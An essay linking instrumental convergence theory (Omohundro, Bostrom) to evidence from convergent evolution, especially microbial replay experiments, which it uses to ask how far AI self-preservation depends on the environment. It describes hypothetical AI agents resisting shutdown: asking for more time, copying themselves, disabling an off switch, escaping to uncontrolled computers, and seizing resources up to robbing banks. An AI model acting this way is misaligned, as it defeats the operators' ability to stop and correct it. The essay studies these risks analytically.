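# How far instrumental convergence depends on the environment: evidence from convergent evolution

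## The question and the two ideas behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will in most situations have reason to pursue the same few instrumental goals, above all their own continued existence and control over resources. Here, an agent is any system that acts to bring about some outcome. Its final goals are those it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are those it pursues only because they help with other goals. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on this thesis, because it implies that an agent with a harmless goal could still come into conflict with people.

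Suppose a firm puts an AI agent in charge of its warehouse stock. Would the agent try to keep itself running when staff decide to switch it off? Would it gather more money, computing power and access than the job needs? And would an agent with almost any other goal do the same, or would this happen only in some environments, such as those where a shutdown threatens the goal, the agent can prevent it, and extra resources are easy to get? People usually discuss instrumental convergence as a claim about goals and less often consider the environment. Evolutionary biologists have debated a similar question for decades: which traits arise repeatedly in unrelated organisms, and how far does that depend on where the organisms live and what they descend from?

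### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrates the argument with a robot whose only aim is to play chess. The robot ranks possible futures by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It plays no more chess if someone turns it off, so it ranks that future very low and ranks any action that would keep it running higher, even if nobody built in a fear of death. Similar reasoning applies to resources. An agent can do better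 at almost any goal with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and a robot whose utility function covers only chess gives no weight to the people it harms in getting them.

Omohundro (2013) later restated this argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* and described how far it could go. The chess robot would have reason to harden itself against damage, store copies of its data in several places, copy itself, and find money for chess books and tutors, by robbing banks if necessary. He compares these tendencies to human and animal drives, which also operate unless something contradicts them.

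In this argument, a good deal depends implicitly on the agent's surroundings. The robot has reason to stop the roboticist for good only if it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it. Omohundro also allows that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its own goals, and that a defeated military system would accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. But he also offers a reason to think that surroundings matter less for an AI than for an animal. Rivals in a market or in nature profit from one another's irrational behaviour, which pushes each of them to behave more rationally, but only where a rival is already exploiting the weakness. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could consider every potential weakness and remove each one that would not take too many resources to remove. Its foresight would then partly replace the pressure that competitors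 put on an organism.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he held that several instrumental values would, if attained, raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

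The sentence contains two ranges, one of final goals and one of situations, and a means could easily be useful for many goals but only in a few situations. A seat in a lifeboat helps every passenger on a sinking ship, whatever their goals, but it helps none of them once they are ashore. Bostrom gives a similar example. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and points out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Filing taxes is thus a fairly convergent instrumental goal for human beings, but only, as he notes, in contemporary societies. Where there is no tax office, people have no such reason to file, even if their final goals are the same.

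Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent is still around later, it can often act then to make success more likely, so it has a reason now to ensure its survival. He hedges this by saying that agents that place no value on survival as such would care about it "to some degree", and under a fairly wide range of conditions. However, a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy, provided that something with the same final goals carries on.

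Bostrom goes further on resources. He argues that we should not expect a superintelligence (an agent whose powers of reasoning far exceed any human's) to stop at a modest level of resources just because it has no society to compete in, even though a lot of human accumulation is about status. With mature technology, he says, an agent could use almost any matter and energy for almost any goal, and collecting them would keep getting easier. A single self-copying space probe could begin settling a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, so long as it had no better use for its effort.

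Bostrom says that conclusion is about an agent with extremely advanced technology and no serious rivals. Agents without easy means of getting resources, or without the technology to use them, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. If others have already secured everything within reach, a latecomer may have nothing left to take. He concedes that the strategic considerations for an agent that cannot rule out powerful rivals are poorly understood and may qualify his examples in important ways. He also borrows a case from zoology, though it concerns intelligence and not resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it now has less use.

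Bostrom and Omohundro differ somewhat on whether an agent will repair inconsistent beliefs. Certain inconsistencies let a clever bookmaker arrange a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove such faults in advance if it has the resources. Bostrom thinks an agent that does not expect to meet such a bookmaker has no strong general reason to remove them, and may save effort by leaving them alone. Both allow for the effort a repair takes, but Omohundro treats repair as the normal case, while Bostrom makes it depend on which other agents are around.

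Later expositions have tended to consider a wide range of goals but a narrower range of situations. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a rough test: a type of strategy counts as convergent if at least 90 per cent of utility functions seem to imply a best policy of that type, given what we believe about our universe. The article says that this is a default with exceptions, that developers could deliberately build agents to which it does not apply, and that an agent will drop a generally prudent strategy in situations where something else serves it better. But the test varies the goals while holding the world fixed at our best guess. It is therefore more useful for predicting what an unconfined agent would do in the actual universe than what an agent would do in an environment that people have designed for it, with a short task, a fixed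 budget and few ways of affecting anything else.

### Convergent evolution and the tape of life

An article in Scientific American notes that people ordinarily associate self-preservation with living things, then argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would develop it too, simply because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Living things acquired self-preservation through evolution, which involves no reasoning.

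Members of a population differ, partly because of mutations, which are random changes in their genetic material. Some of these differences affect how well an organism survives and reproduces in its environment. Variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations, a process called natural selection. In biology, fitness is a variant's success at surviving and reproducing in a given environment, so a variant that is fit in one place may be unfit in another. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that favours some variants over others. Zachary Blount explains in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) that natural selection acts only on the fitness of mutations that already exist, regardless of what they might lead to later.

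A common picture for this is a landscape. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of the experimental and comparative evidence, describes it as a map on which every possible genetic make-up has a location and height represents fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill, while mutation and genetic drift (chance differences in which individuals leave descendants) scatter it. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, populations that start in different places will eventually reach it, but if there are many peaks, where a population ends up depends much more on where it started. A change in the environment can also reshape the landscape, turning a hill into a valley. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that the picture is flawed, mainly because real genetic possibilities vary in far too many dimensions to map, but they still find it useful.

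Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages, or lines of descent. Sharks and dolphins are the textbook case. A shark is a fish and a dolphin is a mammal, yet both have a smooth body that tapers at the ends, with a fin on the back and a pair of flippers or fins at the sides. Dolphins did not inherit this shape from fish, since the four-legged land mammals they descend from did not have it. Both lineages evolved it in water, where an animal that has to move fast spends less energy if its body creates little drag, so variants with less drag did better. The two animals still differ in other traits. Dolphins breathe air, and they beat their tails up and down, while sharks sweep theirs from side to side.

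Some biologists reserve the word "convergent" for lineages that had already grown far apart, and use "parallel" for those that started out alike. Blount and colleagues use "convergent" for both, because the line between them is often unclear and the wider usage is more practical. A resemblance also does not prove that lineages shared a selection pressure. Similar traits can arise without adaptation, as Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) point out in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes that live in toxic springs.

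Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the living world came about in this repeatable way, a dispute usually associated with two palaeontologists. One of them, Stephen Jay Gould, imagined in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* rewinding the history of life like a tape to some distant point, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He expected every replay to go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Replaying Life's Tape*). Many animal body plans existed in the Cambrian period, more than 480 million years ago, but only some have descendants today, and Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* summarises his view that mass extinctions worked like lotteries, and that under slightly different conditions the small animal *Pikaia* would have perished, leaving a world without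 vertebrates. Biologists call this dependence on the details of history contingency, a term that needs a more exact definition.

Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, described evolution as "remarkably predictable" and argued that it has "surprisingly few choices". He fully accepts the Darwinian mechanism, but objects that biologists treat convergence as a collection of curiosities when it turns up everywhere, from molecules to social systems. His best-known formulation is that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". On this view, environments pose a finite set of problems with a finite set of workable solutions, so lineages with different histories keep arriving at the same solutions.

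Few biologists now hold either position in its pure form. Experimenters have since run small replays with microbes, and the results partly support each side. Jonathan Losos, who co-wrote the 2018 review, thinks there is little point in adding examples to the two lists. He is quoted in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* on the question he wants answered, "Why does convergence occur sometimes and not others?"

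This is close to what we want to know about AI agents, and biologists have far more evidence. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about agents that did not exist. Evolution has run for about four billion years, in deep water, in deserts and inside other organisms, and in many of these places separate lineages faced similar problems independently. Comparative biologists can treat such cases as natural experiments. There is no comparable evidence from AI yet. A few developers produce the leading systems, using similar methods and overlapping data, so if several of those systems behave alike, the cause may be their common origin rather than anything about agents in general. The systems also have not spent long in more than a few kinds of environment.

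John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2014, compared Bostrom's convergent goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks", adaptations that help organisms in so many environments that evolution arrives at them repeatedly. He also saw a difference, which is that evolution by natural selection has one overarching goal in a variety of environments, while Bostrom's agents may vary in both their goals and their environments.

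Even the one goal is a figure of speech, because selection has no foresight. So the word "convergent" means different things in the two fields. Biologists call a trait convergent when lineages with different ancestry came to have it, whereas Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent when agents with different final goals would have reason to pursue it, even if the same developer built them all at the same time. A critic can object that findings about lineages are therefore weak evidence about goals, and the objection has some force. A dolphin's body is good evidence of what fast swimming requires of animals with different ancestors, but we need a further argument to infer what a chess robot and a stock-keeping program would both try to do.

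## What makes an outcome convergent, and relative to what

Convergent evolution can teach us about agents only through traits that are convergent, which means they must have originated separately at least twice. Many resemblances don't meet this condition. Organisms are often alike because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor, which biologists call homology. For example, sparrows and eagles both have feathers because the last common ancestor of all living birds had them.

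Some biologists reserve the term "parallel evolution" for lineages that started out alike, but it is hard to separate from convergence. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, review several attempts. The oldest is based on kinship, with resemblances called parallel between close relatives and convergent between distant ones. Another is based on the ancestral trait. If two yellow-flowered lineages both turn pink, the change is parallel, but if they started from different colours, it is convergent. Gould preferred to call a change parallel when the same inherited mechanism produces the trait in both lineages. All of these definitions have problems. There is no clear boundary between close and distant relatives, and mechanism does not follow kinship very closely. Beach mice and mammoths share an identical change in a protein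 that affects their colouring, while populations of a single species sometimes evolve the same trait through different genetic changes. Scossa and colleagues conclude that parallelism and convergence form a spectrum and, like Blount and colleagues, use "convergent" for all of it.

We can still learn less about the environment's influence from a case in which the lineages began alike, because their shared starting point may explain the result as well as their environment does. Scossa and colleagues add that selection, limits on what an organism can develop into, and chance usually act together, although most papers on plant chemistry explain convergence by selection alone.

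The number of species with a trait is also a poor guide to whether the trait is convergent. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) gives the example of hooves, which many animals have but, on its account, all inherited from one ancestor. If so, the spread of hoofed animals shows that hooves are not very harmful to them, but it is little evidence about whether unrelated animals in the same environment would evolve hooves. We have to count independent origins rather than species, so the thousands of bird species with feathers count as one case. C4 photosynthesis, a variant of ordinary photosynthesis that requires changes to both a plant's anatomy and its chemistry, counts as at least 61 cases because it has evolved independently at least that many times.

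### Contingent on what?

In ordinary English, "contingent" can mean that something depends on something else, or that it happened by chance. Blount and colleagues point out that Gould often conflated the two meanings. Distinguishing them is useful because a trait can depend on a condition that was itself almost certain to occur.

A trait can be both convergent and contingent under the definition in *Contingency*, a follow-up to Kulveit and rosehadshar's essay from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. Discussions of AI risk often treat the two terms as opposites, calling an outcome convergent if nearly every path leads to it and contingent if it takes particular accidents. *Contingency* instead defines a feature X of a system as contingent on a feature Y of the system's ancestor if X would not have arisen without Y. If X is also convergent, we should expect it to develop repeatedly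 in environments that favour it once systems with Y are common. Kulveit and rosehadshar hold that every convergent trait is also contingent if we look far enough back. A claim that a trait is convergent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the trait is contingent on.

*Contingency* uses trees as an example. Trees evolved many times, from ancestors that were not trees. But every tree is a vascular plant, meaning it has special tissues for carrying water, minerals and the products of photosynthesis, and the evidence suggests that vascular plants arose only once, about 420 to 430 million years ago. Trees are therefore convergent given vascular plants, but contingent on vascular plants having evolved in the first place.

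The first vascular plants had no leaves or roots and probably looked more like modern horsetails than like any tree. This rules out another history that could have produced the same family tree, in which trees evolved once, together with the conducting tissue, and many lineages later stopped being trees.

Without vascular plants, competition for light might still have created some pressure to grow tall. But for roughly 90 per cent of the history of life there was nothing resembling a tall plant, and plants might also have gained height in some quite different way. *Contingency* gives the hypothetical example of mosses that live on giant fungi. The fossil record makes this somewhat plausible, since *Prototaxites*, which many researchers take to be a giant fungus, grew up to eight metres tall in the Devonian period, after the first vascular plants had appeared. The body shape that sharks and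 dolphins share also has a precondition, a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different.

Kulveit and rosehadshar picture the possible forms of an organism as a surface with a basin in it, like a fitness landscape turned upside down so that peaks become low points. Selection pushes a lineage towards the bottom, which they call the attractor state, only once the lineage is inside the basin. Whether it gets in depends on features of the organism and its environment. Inside the basin there is little room for any other outcome, so someone who knew exactly where the rim was could make strong predictions, but they concede that the rim is usually hard to find.

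How easily lineages enter a basin is separate from how steep its sides are, and steeper sides make the lineages inside more alike. Multicellular life has evolved at least 11 times. Kulveit and rosehadshar suggest that the limits of its basin depend on how easily one individual can increase its own capacity and how easily several can coordinate, since specialising brings less benefit if individuals can grow more capable alone or cannot work together. Agency also seems to have arisen in many animals, but in a shallower basin. To predict what an animal will do, we usually need to know its instincts, habits and limitations as well as its goal. Kulveit and rosehadshar tentatively suggest that this is because pursuing a goal consistently takes extra information processing, which is often not worthwhile.

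They count instrumental convergence among the ideas about AI that assume a basin of this kind. They find it plausible that some of these basins do not extend to advanced AI, or that the relevant pressure is weak and only one of many. This is a reason to look for where the basin ends, but it is not yet evidence that AI agents lie outside it.

Experiments on image classifiers have identified one condition on which a convergent outcome depends. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay that applies the biological framework to AI, discusses these experiments, which were run by Fort and colleagues. Ordinary classifiers label ordinary photographs as people do, but adding what looks like faint noise to a picture of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the same answer at every resolution.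 The classifiers then became much harder to fool, and the alterations that still worked made sense to people. For instance, to make a classifier label a cloud as a mountain, an attack had to add a dark outline and leave the white parts as snow. Human-like visual concepts therefore seem to be convergent given images from the internet, but contingent on a requirement of consistency across scales. These experiments concern perception, so they are no evidence about goals, but a useful finding about self-preservation would likewise identify the conditions on which its convergence depends.

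*Contingency* covers only some of the conditions for entering a basin. Although it notes that trees also need the right environment, which excludes deserts, oceans and the Arctic, it deliberately considers only features of ancestors. This simplifies the biology, but for instrumental convergence it leaves out the conditions that people can most easily change. A firm that puts an agent in charge of its stock usually has little influence over how a developer trained the underlying model, but it decides what the agent can access, how long it runs and who can stop it.

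Environmental conditions can be as strict as inherited ones. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, estimate that long-term human habitation requires at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level of atmospheric oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably held that much oxygen for only about the last 400 million years, so for some nine-tenths of the Earth's history people could not have lived here, whatever their ancestors had been like. The rise in oxygen removed a barrier to human evolution but did not cause it. Mills and colleagues also explain how the effects of inherited and environmental barriers should differ. A trait should appear on a single branch of the tree of life if the barrier lies inside the organism and one lineage happens to get past it. If the barrier is environmental, several lineages that already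 have what they need should evolve the trait at about the same time once the barrier is gone, although later extinctions can hide this.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

What a trait is contingent on also depends on how we define it. The narrower the definition, the more generally has to be in place before the trait can appear. So far "tree" has meant a tall, woody, long-lived plant with a trunk, which includes tree ferns and dragon trees and has vascular tissue as its precondition. *Contingency* also considers a stricter definition, which requires the trunk to thicken in a way that forms rings. This excludes tree ferns, dragon trees and coconut palms, and makes trees contingent on a smaller and more recent group, the seed plants. If "tree" means any photosynthetic organism above a certain height, even the imaginary moss on its fungus qualifies, and the precondition becomes the much older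 group of all land plants.

How repeatable evolution appears also depends on how broadly biologists define an outcome. Blount and colleagues report that repeatable outcomes are common in laboratory experiments if we define them broadly, for example as changes in the same gene rather than the same mutation. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs in dead wood, dig them out and eat them. They are convergent if we describe what they do, but not if we describe the anatomy they use, since woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers.

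Similar outcomes may also come from different mechanisms. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* uses simulations of gene regulation to show that species with different ancestral states evolved the same trait through different regulatory programmes when the trait was fairly simple. Fewer programmes could produce a very complex trait, so the species converged on the mechanism as well. So if two AI agents resist shutdown, we cannot infer that they do so for the same reason, particularly if the behaviour is simple enough to have many possible causes.

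We need to define self-preservation with the same care. Suppose the warehouse staff plan to switch their agent off at six o'clock. Defined most loosely, self-preservation might mean acting so that the shutdown does not spoil the task. An agent that finishes its stock count by half past five would qualify, even though it does nothing to prolong its existence. It needs only a task, some knowledge of the deadline and the ability to rearrange its work. We should expect almost any competent agent to do this wherever there are deadlines, and the staff would want it to.

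Suppose instead that the agent asks for another hour. It is now trying to keep itself running, so it needs a way to reach someone who can grant the request and a task that the extra hour would help. To copy itself to another computer, it needs access to that computer and a goal that a copy would serve as well as the original would.

Disabling the off switch requires a good deal more. The agent has to know about the switch and be able to interfere with it. It has to expect that someone will use the switch before its goal is secure, and that the staff won't cut the power when they notice the interference. It must also have no easier way to get the same result, such as leaving good notes for whatever system takes over in the morning, and no disposition that rules out disabling the switch.

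Most of these additional conditions are features of the environment, so evidence for a loose description does not carry over to a strict one. If a hundred agents with different goals all hurry to meet a deadline, self-preservation in the loosest sense is convergent among them, but we would learn almost nothing about whether any of them would disable an off switch. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to prefer futures in which it stays on, which directly supports the looser descriptions but supports the strict one only where the other conditions also hold. Negative results are limited too, because an agent that leaves its off switch alone because it cannot reach it may behave differently with wider access.

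*Contingency* recommends using the narrowest description of an outcome that still covers the potentially catastrophic cases, because narrow features have more preconditions and should therefore be easier to prevent. Its example is situational awareness, an AI model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. A loose definition requires only that the model behave differently in the two settings, while a strict one requires an accurate picture of itself that holds up in unfamiliar environments. *Contingency* suggests, as a preliminary answer, that this ability may be contingent on learning from data that the system's own actions produce. For self-preservation, a reasonable description would be "preventing authorised people from stopping the agent". That excludes meeting deadlines and asking for more time, but includes disabling a switch and escaping to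 a computer that the staff do not control.

### What a single origin shows

*Contingency* also uses the tree example to suggest that because vascular plants evolved only once, they could easily never have evolved at all. This inference is much weaker than the one from many origins to convergence. If a trait arose 61 times, something must have made it likely, but if we know of only one origin, the trait may have been improbable or we may see only one case for some other reason.

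An innovation that seems unique may have evolved more than once, with the other cases leaving no trace. Mills and colleagues describe how the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tested this idea in 2006. He found that seemingly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago. He then looked at groups that had independently, and fairly recently, evolved a repeated innovation, such as the labral tooth that some marine snails use to catch prey. Among the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out, and after a billion years there might be no evidence that they existed.

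Mills and colleagues give a living example. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a plastid, the part of a plant or algal cell that carries out photosynthesis, only once. That happened more than a billion years ago, and the descendants of that cell include over 500,000 species of land plants. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* has acquired similar structures from a different bacterium within the last 140 million years, and some researchers now regard these as plastids in the making. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a separate origin of plastids.

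Vermeij's figures show how easily evidence of repeats could vanish, but not how much did. We would expect unique innovations to be concentrated in the distant past if evidence decays with time, but also if the early innovations really were improbable or prevented later ones. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij drew the stronger conclusion that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life. The article also cites Conte and colleagues, who found that lineages are less likely to repeat an adaptation the longer they have been apart. The two results may be compatible, because Conte and colleagues counted only repeats that arose through the same genetic processes, whereas Vermeij was interested in similar adaptations however they arose. How common convergence appears to be again depends partly on how the outcome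 is described.

A trait may also evolve only a few times because the first lineages to evolve it keep others from doing so. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, studied why organisms have evolved ways to get energy from light only twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a simpler pigment called retinal. They modelled how much energy each system yields for the protein it requires, at light levels from near darkness to full sunlight. Chlorophyll systems did better in dim light and retinal systems in bright light. The crossover was at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, close to the level above which retinal is over-represented in the ocean. Together the two systems cover the whole range, so a new and still inefficient system would lose to at least one of them wherever it appeared.

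Burnetti and colleagues propose that retinal came first, so they need to explain why it did not keep out chlorophyll. Even a crude chlorophyll system could have used light to build living matter from carbon dioxide, which retinal systems cannot do, so it had an advantage even if it was no better than retinal at supplying energy. Their model explains well how the two coexist, but the exclusion of later rivals is more of an inference, since nobody has watched a third system arise and fail. Such claims can be contentious. Booth and Doolittle, whom Mills and colleagues cite, called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove similar lineages to extinction by competing with them.

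A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions it arose in. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it. Life could not begin the same way in the open air now, however easily it began the first time. Resource acquisition could work similarly. In Bostrom's case of the latecomer who finds everything already taken, we would see only one agent with large holdings, but that would not show that the others had no reason to want them.

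To show that a single origin was a matter of luck, we need evidence other than the number of origins. We have such evidence for the great diversification of mammals, because the extinction of the dinosaurs made room for them and was caused by an asteroid that might well have missed. Blount and colleagues cite the philosopher John Beatty, for whom an outcome is contingent if it depends on a history that did not have to happen. In the tree example, the evidence for dependence is stronger than the evidence that the history could have been different. A tall plant needs tissue that carries water upwards, and every known tree has it. The claim that this tissue might never have evolved rests largely on its having evolved once, but a second lineage that developed such tissue later, in the shade of the first, might have left no trace.

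## When evolution repeats itself and when it does not

Replaying Gould's tape would help show whether a trait that evolved only once was a matter of luck. Biologists can't replay the whole history of life, but they can replay evolution on a small scale with microbes, because a flask holds millions of cells, several generations pass in a day, and frozen cells will grow again when thawed years later.

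Blount and colleagues describe three kinds of replay. In a parallel replay, researchers start several populations from the same ancestor and keep them in identical conditions, so any differences must come from chance, mainly from which mutations arise and in what order. In an analytic replay, they restart one population from samples frozen at different times, which shows when a particular outcome became likely. In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve apart, and then researchers move them all to one new environment to see whether they respond alike.

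Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species. Populations in the same conditions usually gained similar amounts of fitness. They often differed more in the traits behind those gains, and still more in the underlying genetic changes. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety, so the survey shows a pattern but cannot be used to estimate how often evolution repeats itself.

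### One population in twelve

The best-studied parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, his laboratory transfers a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria grow until the glucose runs out. After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Many of the same genes have changed in several populations, though seldom at the same point in the DNA. Most of the populations do about equally well on glucose but differ a good deal on other foods, so a test in their usual environment makes them look more alike than they are.

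The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which the researchers add to bind metals. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because *citT*, the gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, is active only without oxygen. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on the citrate, and its numbers increased several-fold. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the 12 populations to have done so (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

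Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in this population. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting the population from 16 points in its frozen history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. If citrate use needed only one rare mutation, early samples should have evolved it as often as late ones. It evolved again only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later, so something before that point had made it more likely.

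Later work, which Blount and colleagues summarise, explains much of the delay. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but it could not spread because cells with mutations that improved growth on glucose had a much larger advantage and outcompeted any citrate users. These glucose mutations also made citrate use harmful. Between generations 10,000 and 29,000, further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. Some of them seem to have been adaptations to feeding on acetate, a by-product of glucose. By then, large improvements on glucose were no longer sweeping through the population, so weak citrate users survived long enough to acquire the mutations that made them strong. A useful trait can therefore fail to spread while a more useful one is available.

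### The same trait within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that the daily routine caused the long wait. In Lenski's flasks, citrate is the only remaining food for just part of each day, until fresh glucose arrives. Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave the bacteria much longer with only citrate. In some flasks, citrate was the only food from the start. Others also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, after which the cells had only citrate for the rest of the week. The team isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the earliest after 12 generations.

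The flasks with the same citrate concentration as Lenski's give the fairest comparison with his populations. They ran for nine weeks, or about 54 generations.

| Starting strain | Transfers | Populations that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| REL606, the strain Lenski uses | Daily | 1 of 12, in over 65,000 generations |
| REL606 | Weekly | 6 of 12, in nine weeks |
| B, a related strain | Weekly | 4 of 12, in nine weeks |
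| K-12, another laboratory strain | Weekly | 15 of 16, in nine weeks |

Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, proposed a mechanism for the difference, which starts when a cell accidentally duplicates the stretch of DNA that contains *citT*. The extra copies let in slightly more citrate and provide more opportunities for a rare rearrangement that places the gene next to a control sequence that works in oxygen. But cells lose such duplications easily, at about 1 per cent per generation, and the duplications probably slow growth on glucose. A slightly improved lineage can multiply and improve further if the bacteria have a week on citrate, but if they have less than a day, it may disappear when glucose returns and the researchers discard 99 per cent of the culture.

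Roth and Maisnier-Patin conclude that the 15-year delay may not reflect any need for an earlier preparatory mutation, though they present this as a model to test. The instability of the duplications seems to be only part of the explanation, because a loss of 1 per cent per generation would remove only about 6 per cent of them over the six or seven generations of a daily cycle. Slower growth on glucose would have to account for much of the rest.

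Some of the dispute that followed was about words. Van Hofwegen and colleagues had argued that no new genetic information evolved, since the bacteria only activated a gene they already had. A 2016 post on the blog Sandwalk described this as part of a strategy to deny that natural processes can explain large evolutionary changes. Taylor's news article on the dispute, *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called it more a matter of semantics than of science. Blount and colleagues replied in one sentence of their 2018 review that obtaining the additional mutants had required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection".

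The reply is accurate, but prolonged selection is a different environment. The two sets of results are compatible because each group varied what the other held constant. Blount, Borland and Lenski put samples with different histories through the same treatment, so short periods of selection cannot explain why only the later samples succeeded. Van Hofwegen and colleagues started with bacteria without this history and changed the environment, and half of their REL606 flasks succeeded within weeks. Citrate use was therefore contingent on particular earlier mutations when the bacteria were transferred daily, but not when they went for days without other food. Van Hofwegen and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that Lenski's experiments "negate Gould's theory of contingency".

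Other conditions mattered in both environments. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues deleted *citT*, citrate use never evolved. When they deleted *dctA*, a gene that helps the cell recover a compound it loses while importing citrate, they obtained only one mutant, after 134 days. The difference between the strains in the table probably has a similar cause. A later letter defending their interpretation, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, explains that B strains need an extra mutation to activate *dctA* and K-12 does not. The mutants from B and REL606 grew only weakly on citrate, and the team did not continue the experiment to see whether they would improve. The other food in the flask may also have mattered, since five of the six REL606 mutants came from flasks with glycerol and only one from the glucose medium that matched Lenski's, but with so few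 flasks this could be chance.

Anyone who had seen only Lenski's 12 populations would have concluded that citrate use is a rare accident in *E. coli*. We could make the same mistake about AI agents' behavior if we observed them in only one environment, particularly one that always offered an easier way to reach their goals.

### How much of the past survives

A historical difference experiment can measure how much adaptation, chance and history each contribute to an outcome. Travisano and colleagues ran the first experiment to do this explicitly, again with Lenski's bacteria, as Blount and colleagues describe in their review. After the 12 populations had evolved on glucose for 2,000 generations, the researchers took one clone from each, started three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

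In this design, a rise in the average fitness of all the populations is due to adaptation. Differences among the three populations from one clone are due to chance, since they began alike and lived in the same conditions. Differences between the descendants of different clones are due to history. The clones at first differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, although none of them had evolved on it during the experiment. By the end, their descendants were nearly equal in fitness, so adaptation had largely erased the effect of history on this trait.

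Animal populations can also lose their differences quickly. Virginie Orgogozo, in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes an experiment in which populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* from three latitudes evolved the same body size, fecundity and resistance to starvation after 22 generations in the laboratory.

A population's history often remains visible in its genes even when it no longer affects fitness. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports this pattern in a virus. In some experiments, history also affected fitness, as when two closely related variants of another virus differed distinctly in their capacity for further adaptation. Blount and colleagues tentatively conclude that the longer populations have been apart, and the more their earlier environments differed, the less able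 selection is to make them alike.

Computer simulations let researchers control history exactly, and the results of the gene regulation simulations mentioned earlier have a simple mathematical explanation. In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan simulated 20 lineages with 50 regulatory genes each. The lineages first drifted apart at random, and then all came under selection for the same set of trait values. In the model, a lineage is perfectly adapted when

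CX = z

X is a list of how active each of the 50 genes is, C records how strongly each gene affects each trait, and z is the list of trait values that selection favours. If selection acts on only a few traits, there are many solutions, just as infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy 2x + 3y = 12. Each lineage then tends to evolve towards a solution near its starting point, so the differences between lineages persist. Each extra trait adds an equation. With 50 traits and 50 genes there is generally no more than one solution, and lineages have to move towards it wherever they start. This is why the simulated lineages converged on the same mechanism when the trait was complex.

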